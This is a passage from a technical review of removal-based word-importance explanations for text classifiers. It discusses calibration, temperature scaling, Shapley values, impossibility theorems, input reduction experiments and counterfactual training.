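Even marginal scores depend on the data as well as the model, because they compare the input with an average over data. Janzing and colleagues discuss a model that adds two independent features, each equal to 1 or 2. When both are 2, a feature that is 2 in 90% of cases gets a score of 0.1, and one that is 2 in 10% of cases gets 0.9, although the model uses both features in the same way. They consider this sensible because the rarer value moves the output further from its average.

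*Causal Shapley Values* (2020) offers a third option, which fills gaps according to how the features influence one another in the world. The scores equal those of marginal removal when a common cause produces the correlation between two features, and the symmetric version of the conditional scores when the features influence each other in a cycle. This method requires a causal diagram of the features, and it's not obvious what that would look like for the words of a sentence. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) still describes the choice of how to fill gaps as a source of controversy.

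Janzing and colleagues have the better argument if the goal is to find which words a classifier relied on, because it is false to credit a word the classifier didn't use. In text, however, marginal removal means inserting words from unrelated documents, and a placeholder ignores the context in much the same way. The resulting scores may describe the model accurately, but they largely describe its behaviour on nonsensical text.

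### Information minus calibration error

The interpretation of u(S) as a true probability needed an optimal model. Decker, Tresp and Buettner (2025), in *Why Uncertainty Calibration Matters for Reliable Perturbation-based Explanations*, study what happens when the model's probabilities are unreliable on incomplete inputs. They begin with global importance, since calibration describes groups of predictions. The loss on one example is the negative log-probability of the correct label, and the predictive power v(S) of a set of features is the fall in average loss when those features are present instead of none:

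v(S) = average loss with no features − average loss with S

Their theorem splits this into three terms:

v(S) = D(P_Y ‖ f_∅) + I(f_S ; Y) − CE(f_S)

Here f_S is the model's output when only S remains, f_∅ is its output when nothing remains, and Y is the correct label. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much two distributions differ and is zero when they are equal. The first term, the baseline bias, compares the actual class frequencies P_Y with the output on an empty input. The second is the mutual information between output and label, or how much knowing the output reduces uncertainty about the label. The last is the calibration error, the average divergence between the class frequencies among inputs that get the same output and that output.

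The proof is short if the empty input always gives the same output. The average loss with S is the uncertainty about the label that remains once the output is known, plus the calibration error. The average loss with no features is the original uncertainty about the label plus the baseline bias. Subtracting one from the other gives the three terms.

Suppose half of the reviews in a set are positive. With only S left, the model gives one half of the set a 0.9 probability of being positive and the other half 0.1, but 70% of the first group and 30% of the second are actually positive. On an empty text the model outputs 0.8. With natural logarithms, the baseline bias is 0.223, the information 0.082 and the calibration error 0.154, so the predictive power is 0.152. If the outputs were calibrated, they would be 0.7 and 0.3 for the two groups and 0.5 for the empty text. Only the information would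 then remain, and the predictive power would be 0.082. Poor calibration can thus make a set of features look more useful than it is, because the bias on the empty text can outweigh the calibration error.

The baseline bias is the same for every S, so it cancels when one set is compared with another. For the global version of leave-one-out, this gives

v(N) − v(N without i) = information lost + rise in calibration error

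If deleting "the" from every review loses no information about the sentiment but raises the calibration error by 0.05, the word gets an importance of 0.05, all of it a side effect of deletion. Perhaps the most useful consequence of the theorem is an exact measure of how much of an importance score comes from the model's unreliability on ablated inputs.

Calibration cannot restore information that the model fails to extract. A model that outputs the class frequencies whenever a word is missing is perfectly calibrated on ablated inputs, but its predictive power on them is zero, however informative the remaining words are. Decker and colleagues show that, under perfect calibration, predictive power equals the information in the model's output. Covert and colleagues have a stronger result for optimal models with conditional removal, where predictive power equals the information in the features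 themselves.

The decomposition measures success at predicting true labels, whereas a faithful explanation describes the model as it is, including any overconfidence. Temperature scaling never changes the predicted class, as Decker and colleagues argue in defence of recalibration, but it does change leave-one-out scores, because they are differences in confidence.

### A bound that is always true

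For a local explanation, Decker and colleagues compare the actual scores φ_i with the scores φ*_i that a perfectly calibrated version of the model would give. They state that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

(1/d) Σ_i (φ_i − φ*_i)² ≤ 2 CE_max + √(8 log(1/δ))

where d is the number of features and CE_max is the largest calibration error over all subsets of features. They conclude that reliable explanations require good calibration on the ablated inputs and not just on intact ones.

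The inequality doesn't support much of that conclusion. For a guarantee that holds with 95% probability, δ is 0.05 and the second term is √(8 × 2.996), or about 4.9. Leave-one-out scores lie between −1 and 1, so two of them can differ by at most 2, and the average squared difference can't exceed 4, which is less than 4.9. The same limit applies to Shapley values of a probability. The inequality would therefore hold even for the scores of two unrelated models, whatever their calibration.

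Lowering the confidence level helps little. The second term drops below 4 only if δ exceeds 0.135, so any guarantee with a probability above about 86.5% is uninformative. At δ = 0.5 the term is still 2.35, which allows a typical error of 1.5 in scores that never exceed 1. Perfect calibration would not reduce the term either. If the calibration error were zero for every subset, the actual and ideal scores would be identical, but the bound would still be 4.9.

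The second term has the same form as Hoeffding's inequality for a single draw of a quantity between 0 and 4. The inequality is useful for averages of many draws, where the corresponding term shrinks as the number of draws grows, but here there is only one text, so the term does not shrink.

The first term is informative about the average text. The perfectly calibrated version of the model replaces each output with the class frequencies among inputs that receive that output. For any class, Pinsker's inequality limits the squared difference between the original and calibrated probabilities to half the divergence between the two distributions, which averages at most CE_max/2 over texts. A leave-one-out score is the difference between the probabilities for the intact and ablated texts, so its error is the difference between the errors in those probabilities. The square of a difference is at most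 twice the sum of the squares, so the average squared error of the scores is at most 2 × (CE_max/2 + CE_max/2) = 2 CE_max.

With a largest calibration error of 0.02, the average squared error is at most 0.04, which corresponds to a typical error of 0.2. Markov's inequality gives a limit that covers 95% of texts, but it is 20 times larger, at 0.8, which is nearly useless. Good calibration on ablated inputs therefore guarantees that scores are close to their calibrated values on average across a dataset, but it guarantees very little about any particular highlighted sentence. An upper bound also cannot show that poor calibration does harm, since the actual error may be far below the limit, so that question has to be tested experimentally.

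### One temperature, two classes, one order

Temperature scaling is the usual remedy for poor calibration, but in the simplest case it cannot change which words look most important. With two classes, confidence depends only on the gap g between the logit of the predicted class and the logit of the other. At temperature T it is

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−g/T))

Let g be the gap for the intact text and g_i the gap after deleting word i. The leave-one-out score of word i is p(g) − p(g_i). Since p(g) is the same for every word and p(g_i) rises with g_i at every positive temperature, the word whose deletion leaves the smallest gap always has the highest score. Using the same temperature for every text therefore changes the sizes of the scores but not their order or signs.

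Suppose the gap is 4 for the intact text, 3 without word A and 1 without word B.

| | Confidence, intact | Score of A | Score of B | B's score divided by A's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T = 1 | 0.982 | 0.029 | 0.251 | 8.5 |
| T = 2 | 0.881 | 0.063 | 0.258 | 4.1 |

A reader might notice the change in a display that divides each score by the total, as Wallace and colleagues' does, because A's share of the colour rises from about 10% to 20%. But any measure that uses only the ranking of the words gives the same result at both temperatures. If the order of leave-one-out scores on a two-class task changes after recalibration, something other than a single temperature must have caused it.

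Shapley values are not constrained in this way, because they combine texts with different numbers of missing words. In a text of three words A, B and C, the Shapley value of A minus that of B is the average of two differences: the output for A alone minus the output for B alone, and the output for A and C minus the output for B and C. Suppose the classifier produces these differences.

| Words kept | Logit gap | Confidence at T = 1 | Confidence at T = 2 |
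|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0.731 | 0.622 |
| B | 0 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| A, C | 2 | 0.881 | 0.731 |
| B, C | 6 | 0.998 | 0.953 |

At T = 1, A's Shapley value is higher than B's by (0.231 − 0.117)/2 = 0.057. At T = 2, it is lower by 0.050. Gaps of 2 and 6 both give probabilities near 1 at T = 1, so those probabilities differ little, but they differ more at T = 2. LIME also combines deletions of different numbers of words, so changing the temperature can reorder its coefficients as well.

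ReCalX, the remedy that Decker and colleagues propose, fits separate temperatures for different amounts of deletion. In a leave-one-out calculation, every ablated text is missing one word, so they all get the same temperature, and with two classes the order of the scores still can't change. If the intact text gets a different temperature, all the scores shift by the same amount, and some may change sign.

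With three or more classes, even leave-one-out can rank words differently when the temperature T changes, because confidence depends on the predicted class's lead over each rival. Suppose the predicted class leads both rivals by 6 in the intact text. Deleting A reduces both leads to 3, while deleting B changes them to 2 and 10. At T = 1, the nearest rival has the most effect on confidence, so B scores higher than A (0.114 against 0.086). At T = 2, more distant rivals have a greater effect than at T = 1, and A scores higher than B (0.218 against 0.182).

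### Small changes to the text or the model

Ideally, explanations are also stable, meaning that nearly identical inputs get nearly identical explanations. In *On the Robustness of Removal-Based Feature Attributions* (2023), Lin, Covert and Lee prove that the change in a removal-based explanation is at most proportional to the change in the input. The constant of proportionality depends on the model, the removal operation and how the method summarises the results.

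The main assumption is that the model is Lipschitz continuous, meaning its output changes by at most a fixed constant L times the distance between two inputs. Suppose each word is represented by its embedding and removed by setting that embedding to zero. Removing the same word from two texts then never moves them further apart. If the texts are a distance ε apart, the model's outputs on them differ by at most Lε, and so do its outputs after the word is removed from both. Each leave-one-out score therefore changes by at most 2Lε. Gradient-based explanations need the stronger assumption that the gradient itself changes smoothly. Lin, Covert and Lee found that weight decay, a standard penalty on large weights during training, was effective at making both kinds of explanation more stable.

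The result is less reassuring for text than for photographs because words are discrete, and swapping one for a synonym may move an embedding a long way. If L is 5 and the distance is 0.3, the result allows a score to change by up to 3, which is more than the width of its whole range, from −1 to 1. Stability also doesn't guarantee accuracy, since a method that gives every word the same score for every text is perfectly stable.

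Lin, Covert and Lee also consider changes to the model, where conditional removal has an advantage. If two models differ by at most ε on every input that a method uses, their leave-one-out scores differ by at most 2ε. Conditional removal uses realistic inputs, so models that behave alike on real data get similar explanations. Deletion and marginal removal guarantee this only if the models also behave alike on unnatural inputs. A dishonest developer could exploit this by building a model that uses a forbidden feature on real cases but not on unnatural inputs, so that marginal scores don't reveal the problem. Conditional removal protects against this because it ignores how a model behaves on impossible inputs, which is also why it is unfair to the two-feature model of Janzing and colleagues.

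### Questions that scores cannot answer

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves a more discouraging result about Shapley values and similar methods. It applies to any method that is complete, meaning that the scores add up to the model's output minus a baseline, and linear, meaning that if one model is the sum of two others, its scores are the sums of theirs. SHAP satisfies both conditions, as does integrated gradients, which adds up the gradient along a straight path from a baseline input to the actual one. For moderately rich model classes, which easily include neural networks, such a method can do no better than random guessing at inferring how the model behaves, including when it is used to describe the model's behaviour near an input, find spurious features or tell people what to change to get a different decision.

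A model with one feature illustrates the difficulty. Suppose the feature takes the values 1 to 5, equally often, and consider two models.

| Feature value | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output of model P | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.3 |
| Output of model Q | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.2 |

Models P and Q both output 0.5 on average and 0.8 at a value of 3, so completeness forces the score to be 0.3 for both. Someone at 3 who wants a higher output should move to 4 under model P but to 2 under model Q, and the score doesn't show this difference. Running the model once at 4 would show which direction raises the output. Bilodeau and colleagues likewise recommend defining the task concretely and then evaluating the model repeatedly on inputs chosen for that task, which can work better than many complex attribution methods.

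The theorem shows that Shapley values can be uninformative, but not that they are uninformative for every trained network. It also applies only to model classes that meet its condition. For a linear model, anyone who knows whether a feature is above or below its average can tell the direction of its effect from the marginal score β_i(x_i − μ_i). A defender of SHAP would need evidence that the network in question is closer to the linear case than to P and Q, and the scores can't provide that evidence.

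Leave-one-out falls outside the theorem because it isn't complete, as its scores for "Not bad" showed. It's also the simplest case of what Bilodeau and colleagues recommend, because it tests a concrete question, how the prediction changes when a word is deleted, by running the model on the input without that word. That test doesn't cover other questions, such as how the prediction would change if the word were replaced with a milder one.

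*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves a separate result about rankings of strongly correlated features, and the proof has been checked by computer in the language Lean. No ranking can be faithful to each model, stable from one equally good model to the next, and complete, which here means that it orders every pair of features (Bilodeau and colleagues use "complete" differently). The proof assumes only the Rashomon property, which holds when equally good models can rank the same features differently. Suppose one training run produces a classifier that relies on "Diane" and another produces an equally accurate one that relies on "Lane". A faithful ranking that orders the two words has to change from one classifier to the other, so it can't be stable. Someone explaining a single deployed classifier can accept this instability, because only that classifier makes the decisions, but someone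 who wants to know which words matter in film reviews generally would do better to leave the two words tied.

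## Deleting the least important word until the prediction changes

Leave-one-out assumes that a model's confidence after words are deleted measures the evidence in the words that remain. The proofs show what follows if this assumption fails, but only experiments can show whether real models violate it. In the best-known experiment, Feng and colleagues repeatedly deleted the word with the lowest importance score for as long as the model's prediction stayed the same. If the scores are right, the words left at the end should be the ones that matter. Often only one or two words were left, and they meant nothing to people, yet the model was about as confident as before.

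### Input reduction

The procedure, called input reduction, has three steps:

1. Score every word in the text.
2. Delete the word with the lowest score.
3. Run the model on the shorter text. If the prediction is the same, go back to step 1. If it has changed, restore the last word and stop.

The method has to recalculate the scores after every deletion. Full leave-one-out scoring could take 20 + 19 + … + 1 = 210 model runs for a 20-word text, so Feng and colleagues used the gradient shortcut throughout.

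Deleting the lowest-scoring word every time may not produce the shortest text. They therefore added beam search, which keeps several partly reduced versions at once and tries deleting each of the k lowest-scoring words, where k = max(1, min(5, L − 3)) and L is the number of words left. This gives five candidates when eight or more words are left, falling to one when four or fewer are left.

Each of the three main tasks has two inputs, and the procedure shortens only one of them. All the models processed text with recurrent networks.

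| Dataset | Task | Shortened | Left intact | Mean length after reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD | find the answer to a question in a paragraph | question | paragraph | 2.27 words |
| SNLI | decide whether a premise entails a hypothesis, contradicts it or does neither | hypothesis | premise | 1.50 words |
| VQA | answer a question about a picture | question | picture | 2.30 words |

Confidence fell slightly on SQuAD and SNLI and rose on VQA. According to the paragraph in one SQuAD example, Nikola Tesla used John Jacob Astor's $100,000 for his Colorado Springs experiments. The model correctly answered "What did Tesla spend Astor's money on?" with a confidence of 0.78. When the question was reduced to the single word "did", the model gave the same answer with a confidence of 0.91. The sufficiency of "did" is 0.78 − 0.91 = −0.13. Lower is better, so "did" would count as an excellent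 explanation by that measure.

### Where did the Broncos practise?

Another SQuAD paragraph describes the preparations for a Super Bowl. The Panthers used the San Jose State practice facility, and the Broncos practised at Stanford University. The model predicts the first and last words of the answer separately and picks the span with the highest product of the two probabilities. It answered "Stanford University" in every row of this table. The products are calculated from the published probabilities.

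| Question | Start | End | Product | Next deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Where did the Broncos practice for the Super Bowl? | 0.90 | 0.89 | 0.80 | Broncos |
| Where did the practice for the Super Bowl? | 0.92 | 0.88 | 0.81 | the |
| Where did practice for the Super Bowl? | 0.91 | 0.88 | 0.80 | for |
| Where did practice the Super Bowl? | 0.92 | 0.89 | 0.82 | Bowl |
| Where did practice the Super? | 0.94 | 0.90 | 0.85 | the |
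| Where did practice Super? | 0.93 | 0.90 | 0.84 | Where |
| did practice Super? | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.20 | |

The first deletion, "Broncos", makes the question unanswerable, because no other word in it distinguishes the two teams. But the product rises from 0.80 to 0.81, so "Broncos" has a leave-one-out score of about −0.01. Confidence falls sharply only five deletions later, when "Where" is deleted.

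A heatmap of the original question would leave "Broncos" uncoloured, and most readers would call that a mistake. Feng and colleagues argue that the model is at fault and that leave-one-out correctly exposes this. They are right about what the score measures, since the model's confidence doesn't fall when only "Broncos" is deleted. The score is therefore faithful to the model, even though it looks implausible to readers.

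The model may still use "Broncos" when the name is present and happen to guess correctly when it is absent. Similarly, the low scores in "Funny, charming" didn't mean that the classifier ignored both compliments. Replacing "Broncos" with "Panthers" would help to test this, because a model that still answered "Stanford University" would clearly not be using the name. Feng and colleagues don't report that test.

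Welbl, Minervini and colleagues (2020) ran this kind of test on a large scale in *Undersensitivity in Neural Reading Comprehension*. They argue that reduced inputs are usually unnatural, so it is unclear how a model should respond to them. They therefore replaced names in questions with other names of the same type and looked for changes that made BERT more confident in its original answer. BERT correctly answered "What was Fort Caroline renamed to after the Spanish attack?" with a probability of 0.98. When they replaced "Fort Caroline" with "Robert Oppenheimer", it gave the same answer with a probability of 0.99.

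With up to six replacements per question, they found such a change for 54.7% of the questions that BERT answered. Of the 100 altered questions they inspected, 84 required a different answer or had none. This BERT model had been trained on a version of SQuAD with over 43,000 unanswerable questions. That training helped, since a small search succeeded on 34% of questions, compared with 70% for a model trained on the older version, which has no unanswerable questions. At least some models therefore do neglect crucial names, in well-formed questions as well as in fragments.

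Feng and colleagues concede that leave-one-out would miss the problem if it appeared only after several deletions. LIME and KernelSHAP do run the model on texts with many words deleted, so the model's unreliable confidence on such texts can affect their scores.

### What people made of the fragments

To check whether the fragments were meaningless, Feng and colleagues took 200 examples per task that the model had classified correctly. One group of crowd workers did the task with the original inputs and another with the reduced ones. Workers also said whether they preferred each reduced input or the same number of words picked at random from the original.

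| | Human accuracy, original | Human accuracy, reduced | Preferred the reduced input to the random one |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD (F1) | 80.58 | 31.72 | 53.70% |
| SNLI, entailment | 76.40% | 27.66% | 42.31% |
| SNLI, neutral | 55.40% | 52.66% | 50.64% |
| SNLI, contradiction | 76.20% | 60.60% | 49.87% |
| VQA | 76.11% | 40.60% | 61.60% |

F1 measures the overlap between the words of an answer and those of the correct answer. The models' own accuracy on these inputs did not change, because input reduction preserves every prediction.

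Accuracy probably dropped only a little on neutral examples because "neutral" is a natural choice for anyone who can't tell what a hypothesis says, not because people understood the fragments. But the fragments did give workers some information. If workers had chosen among the three SNLI labels without regard to the fragment, their accuracies on the three classes would add up to 100%. They add up to 141%, compared with 208% for the original hypotheses.

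Workers' preferences were close to an even split, with two exceptions. They preferred the reduced question on VQA and random words on SNLI entailment. So the gradient scores selected somewhat more sensible words than chance only for questions about pictures.

People's confusion is only indirect evidence that a model should be uncertain. A model trained on hundreds of thousands of examples may have learned regularities in the dataset that a crowd worker has never seen. In SNLI, for example, the hypotheses are known to contain so many clues to the label that a model can do well without the premise.

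### Overconfidence and shifting heatmaps

Feng and colleagues give two diagnoses, the first of which is overconfidence. They compare the reduced inputs to "rubbish examples" in computer vision, images of pure noise that a network confidently assigns to a class. Training by maximum likelihood rewards a model for giving high probability to the correct label of real examples, but not for having low confidence on an input that has no correct label.

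Guo and colleagues had found that networks keep growing more confident late in training without becoming more accurate, so Feng and colleagues tested whether training for too long explained their results. They repeated input reduction on the SQuAD model after each pass through the training data. The early versions gave similar results, so stopping sooner would not have helped.

The second diagnosis is that the explanation itself is unstable. Another SQuAD question is "What company won free advertisement due to QuickBooks contest?" After "contest" is deleted, leave-one-out ranks "advertisement" as the most important word. "QuickBooks" has the lowest score, so it is deleted next, and "advertisement" then becomes the least important word. Feng and colleagues call this second-order sensitivity, because the model's output barely changes but its response to further deletions changes a lot.

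In the earlier notation, the score of word i before the deletion of word j, minus its score afterwards, is

u(N) − u(N without i) − u(N without j) + u(N without i and j)

Deleting a word leaves every other word's score unchanged only if the words contribute independently. A heatmap that shifts as words are deleted therefore violates the assumption that single scores can summarise words that work together. Overconfidence violates the separate assumption about confidence, and either failure can occur without the other. For example, a model that adds up a fixed logit for each word can be unreasonably confident about a fragment, but its logit scores never shift.

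A word's score can shift even when the model is behaving sensibly. In "Funny, charming", deleting "funny" raises the score of "charming" from 0.01 to 0.44, because the second compliment matters more once the first is gone. The shift in the coffee question is harder to defend, because there the score fell. Deleting "QuickBooks" turned "advertisement" from the most important word into the least important, even though fewer words were left to support the prediction.

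### Training a model to be unsure

If overconfidence on fragments comes from training, more training might remove it. Feng and colleagues ran input reduction on all the training examples, collected the shortest fragments x̃, and fine-tuned each model to maximise

Σ log f(y | x) + λ Σ H(f(· | x̃))

The first sum rewards correct predictions on intact examples. The second rewards high entropy, H(p) = −Σ p_k log p_k, on the fragments. Entropy is highest when all classes are equally likely. With three classes, it is 1.10 for an even split and 0.11 for probabilities of 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01. The weight λ was 0.001 for SQuAD and SNLI and 0.0001 for VQA.

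The table compares the models before and after fine-tuning. The human results for SNLI are averages over its three classes.

| | Model accuracy, intact inputs | Mean reduced length | Human accuracy, reduced inputs | Preferred to random words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD | 77.41 → 78.03 | 2.27 → 4.97 | 31.72 → 51.61 | 53.7% → 62.8% |
| SNLI | 85.71 → 85.72 | 1.50 → 2.20 | 47.0 → 48.9 | 47.6% → 55.5% |
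| VQA | 61.61 → 61.54 | 2.30 → 2.87 | 40.60 → 51.85 | 61.6% → 61.9% |

This time the Tesla question shrank to "spend Astor money on ?", with a confidence of 0.52, which is clearly better than "did". Accuracy on ordinary inputs hardly changed.

The gains are uneven, though. Human F1 on SQuAD is still 29 points below its level on intact questions, and SNLI hypotheses still shrink to about two words. Longer fragments are also easier to understand whatever words they contain, which may account for part of the rise in human accuracy. The comparison with random fragments of the same length avoids this problem. By that measure, SQuAD and SNLI improved by eight or nine points, but VQA didn't.

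As a control, Feng and colleagues fine-tuned the models on fragments of the same lengths with randomly chosen words. This did not improve accuracy or make the reduced inputs longer, so the models had to learn from the particular fragments that had produced overconfident predictions. Perhaps the models already had fairly low confidence on random fragments. If so, input reduction finds rare failures and overstates a model's confidence on a typical ablated input.

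Fine-tuning also produces a different model, so it can't help explain a decision the original model has already made. The study didn't test whether fine-tuning made leave-one-out scores more faithful. Wallace and colleagues, who include some of the same researchers, instead kept the original model and replaced its confidence with a conformity score based on similar training examples.

Temperature scaling is not a substitute because, on a two-class task, input reduction with leave-one-out scores deletes the same words and stops at the same point at any temperature.

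### Overinterpretation in photographs

In *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies*, Carter, Jain and colleagues (2020) found a similar problem with pixels. They say a classifier overinterprets an image when it finds strong evidence for a class in regions that mean nothing to people. They masked the least important pixels step by step, looking for a minimal set that kept the confidence above a threshold.

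On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, one network classified 92.5% of the full images correctly. It was equally accurate, and slightly more confident, when only 5% of the pixels in each image were kept. Four people who looked at 100 of these reduced images got 19.2% right, where guessing would give 10%. On the larger photographs of ImageNet, another network needed an average of 9% of the pixels to reach 90% confidence. For a picture of a pizza, those pixels came mostly from the plate and the table, and for a traffic light they came from the sky.

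Carter and colleagues dispute that poor calibration alone explains such results. They trained new networks on only the 5% pixel subsets. These networks classified the subsets of unseen images with 92.5% accuracy, which matches the accuracy of ordinary networks on full images. They conclude that the pixels contain real statistical patterns of the dataset. If so, the original network's confidence was justified on images from the same source, though it might not be on images from other sources.

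The experiment doesn't fully establish this, because the choice of pixels may itself reveal the class. For example, if a procedure kept the top left pixel of every cat picture and the top right pixel of every dog picture, a new network could learn to tell cats from dogs by the position of the remaining pixel, whatever its colour. Carter and colleagues chose pixels to preserve the first network's prediction, which was usually correct, so the positions of their pixels could also reveal the class. The same objection applies to the models' unchanged accuracy on reduced text.

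The objection doesn't apply to the control with random pixels. Networks trained on a random 5% of each image reached 50% accuracy, five times the rate of guessing, so a few scattered pixels do hold a lot of information that people can't use. It is unclear how much of the remaining 42 points of accuracy comes from better pixels and how much from traces of the selection.

Other models are more likely to make the same prediction from reduced text than from reduced images. Feng and colleagues gave 150 reduced SNLI hypotheses to a second model with a different design, and it made the same prediction 81.3% of the time, where guessing would give about 33%. When Carter and colleagues gave one network's pixel subsets to other networks trained on full images, accuracy was only 26% to 29%, even for a network of the same design. This is probably because a single word can be a strong clue to an SNLI label,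 so every model trained on SNLI learns it, while a photograph contains thousands of pixel patterns that a model could use instead. If so, the dataset contributes at least as much to the SNLI fragments as poor estimates of uncertainty, which Feng and colleagues considered the main cause.

Averaging the outputs of several networks made the sufficient subsets larger, presumably because a pattern has to produce the prediction in most of the networks at once. Randomly blanking 20% of the pixels in both training and testing also made them larger. For one network, this blanking lowered accuracy on ordinary images from 95.2% to 94.2% but raised it on blurred and otherwise corrupted images from 75.1% to 80.4%.

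### Transformers and language models

The behaviour persisted after the models of 2018 became obsolete. *On the Transferability of Minimal Prediction Preserving Inputs in Question Answering* (2020) repeated input reduction with two transformers, BERT and XLNet, and again found short, uninterpretable fragments that left the prediction unchanged. It considered poor calibration, lack of pretraining and biased datasets as explanations. The fragments were surprisingly independent of the model's design and pretraining, and penalising confidence on them didn't help the models generalise. These results weaken the case that overconfidence is the only cause and that entropy fine-tuning is a general remedy.

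Gupta, Kvernadze and Srikumar (2021), in *BERT & Family Eat Word Salad*, deleted the half of the words with the lowest gradient scores, all at once. RoBERTa, a successor to BERT, kept its prediction for 69% to 83% of inputs, depending on the dataset, although crowd workers judged 86% of the resulting texts incomprehensible. For sentiment this isn't necessarily a fault, since half a review can still contain the word that determines its sentiment. It is harder to justify on tasks that compare two sentences, where even sorting the words of a hypothesis alphabetically left 79% of predictions unchanged on one dataset.

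Better calibration on intact inputs didn't help. Two training methods that roughly halved RoBERTa's calibration error, from 0.11 to 0.06 and 0.05, lowered the share of unchanged predictions on the gradient-based tests by about one point or less. Entropy training worked much better, but it sometimes lowered accuracy by more than a point, a loss that Feng and colleagues had not found. Gupta and colleagues got the best balance by adding an "invalid" class and training RoBERTa to assign damaged text to it. The model then labelled 95% to nearly 100% of the damaged inputs as invalid, depending on the dataset.

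For recent language models, the closest counterpart is *How Much Prompt Is Enough?* (Alfageeh, Gopinath and Alipour, 2026). It shortens a 1,749-character prompt that contains worked examples of turning programming requests into logical formulas. The algorithm keeps deleting pieces of the prompt as long as the model's formulas for two test cases stay the same. Across six models with 8 to 72 billion parameters, it removed 65% of the characters on average and up to 87%. Many of the shortened prompts also worked on other models, but one worked on no other model.

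This resembles input reduction more in its method than in what it reveals. A capable model may need only a hint of the format to do the task properly, so success with a short prompt isn't a sign of overconfidence. The larger models tended to tolerate more deletion, which fits this explanation. Alfageeh and colleagues track the output rather than its probability, so their results don't measure the models' confidence.

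Removing essential information from questions is a fairer test of whether current models still answer the question without "Broncos". *Wrong with Confidence* (2026) gave five language models factual questions in complete and underspecified versions. With the underspecified versions, correct answers fell from 59.9% to 31.8% of prompts, while wrong answers fell only from 38.5% to 34.5%. The models gave no answer in about a third of the underspecified cases, an option that the classifiers of 2018 lacked, and were wrong slightly more often than right when they did answer. *Bridging the Detection-to-Abstention Gap in Reasoning Models under Insufficient Information* (2026) reports that frontier models abstained on only 18.6% to 41.4% of questions that lacked necessary information. It also found that models may detect while reasoning that information is missing and still give a definite answer.

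## Changing how words are removed

Feng and colleagues trained their models on complete questions and sentences, then ran them on fragments such as "did". The models may therefore have been unreasonably confident only because their training included no text with missing words. If so, importance scores should become more trustworthy when researchers remove words less disruptively, or when they train models on some incomplete text.

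### Five ways to remove a word

Hase and colleagues compared five removal operations on BERT and RoBERTa. The table shows what each would do to "shines" in "Diane Lane shines in unfaithful".

| Operation | What happens to "shines" |
|---|---|
| Deletion | it disappears, and the later words move up one place |
| Mask token | a placeholder takes its place |
| Zero vector | an embedding made of zeros takes its place |
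| Attention mask | it keeps its place, but no other word can draw on it |
| Marginalisation | a language model proposes substitutes, and the method averages the predictions over them |

Attention is the step in which a transformer updates its representation of each word with a weighted average over all the words. Attention masking sets the removed word's weight to zero and rescales the other weights so they add up to 1. With masking, "in" remains the fourth word of the review, whereas deletion makes it the third.

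Hase and colleagues trained ten copies of each model on SNLI and ten on SST-2, a collection of short film reviews. Each copy had a different random seed, which determines the random choices in training, such as the order of the examples. They then removed 20%, 50% or 80% of the tokens (words or pieces of words) at random and measured accuracy. Removing words lowers accuracy under any operation, but each operation removed the same tokens, so any difference in accuracy between two operations must come from the operations themselves.

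Attention masks and mask tokens did the least damage. For RoBERTa, the better of the two beat the third-best operation by up to 5.5 percentage points on SNLI and 4.7 on SST-2. For BERT, the margins were 1.6 and 2.4 points. Zero vectors were up to 10.5 points worse than mask tokens for BERT on SST-2. Deletion, the usual choice for leave-one-out and LIME on text, was up to 4.7 points worse than attention masking for RoBERTa on SST-2.

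Marginalisation was often more than 10 points below the best operation, although it is the only one of the five that gives the model whole sentences. One likely reason is that accuracy depends on more than how unfamiliar the text is to the model. Replacing "not" with "very" in "not bad", for example, leaves the text natural but makes its label wrong. The comparison also put marginalisation at a disadvantage, because Hase and colleagues took the majority prediction over ten random removals per text for the other operations but used only one for marginalisation, which was much slower.

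### What an unfamiliar token measures

Critics of removal methods had often argued that, when a model's confidence falls on an ablated input, nobody can tell whether the lost evidence or the strangeness of the input is responsible. Hase and colleagues think this argument is too weak. They argue that the cause is unambiguous for a single trained model, because replacing the words changed the output. A model familiar with the ablated input would have been trained differently, so it would be a different model.

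Their own argument is about what people expect from an explanation. They call an explanation socially misaligned, a term from Jacovi and Goldberg, if it communicates a different kind of information than people expect. For example, a list of words might seem to show what a model based its decision on, when the words were actually chosen after the decision. People expect importance scores to reflect what a model has learned from data, not its random starting weights or a designer's choice of settings.

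In the thought experiment about BERT and single words, each word's score is the model's output for that word minus its output for a lone mask token. Suppose two training runs both give "decent" a 0.70 probability of being positive, but one gives the mask token 0.40 and the other gives it 0.85. The score of "decent" is then 0.30 in the first run and −0.15 in the second, although both models learned the same thing about the word. With single words, the mask token doesn't affect the ranking, because the same number is subtracted from every word's output. In a full sentence the ranking could change too, because the effect of a mask token can vary with the words around it.

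The example probably exaggerates the problem. Most of the text in an ordinary ablated review is familiar to BERT, which also saw many mask tokens in pretraining. Hase and colleagues leave the question of how much seeds and settings influence explanations to future work. Their argument therefore shows one way scores can go wrong, but not how often or how badly they do.

Using unfamiliar inputs is also defensible, because a trained model's response to any input, however strange, is a fact about that model. Chen and colleagues accept evaluation on impossible inputs when the aim is to describe one particular model. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) argues instead that such evaluation is inherently misleading because it depends on properties of the model unrelated to what it learned. Sarpong and Commey likewise call a model's behaviour on such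 inputs "extrapolation, not interpretation".

The two sides are partly answering different questions. If a deployed classifier will receive truncated messages, its users need to know how it responds to them, whatever the cause. Explaining why it called a complete review positive instead requires evidence about how it processes complete reviews, and its response to a token it never learned to interpret is weak evidence of that. The social misalignment objection is strongest for this second question, which is also the one most people take a coloured sentence to answer.

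### Practice with missing words

Hase and colleagues propose counterfactual training as a solution. They double each training batch by adding a damaged copy of every text. The copy keeps the original label and a random 5%, 10%, 20% or 50% of the tokens.

Keeping the label may look like a mistake, since "Diane in" is hardly a positive review. But the model sees many fragments from many reviews. Suppose that 60% of the reviews that could have left a particular fragment are positive. If the model gives the fragment a probability p of being positive, its average loss is

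−0.6 log p − 0.4 log(1 − p)

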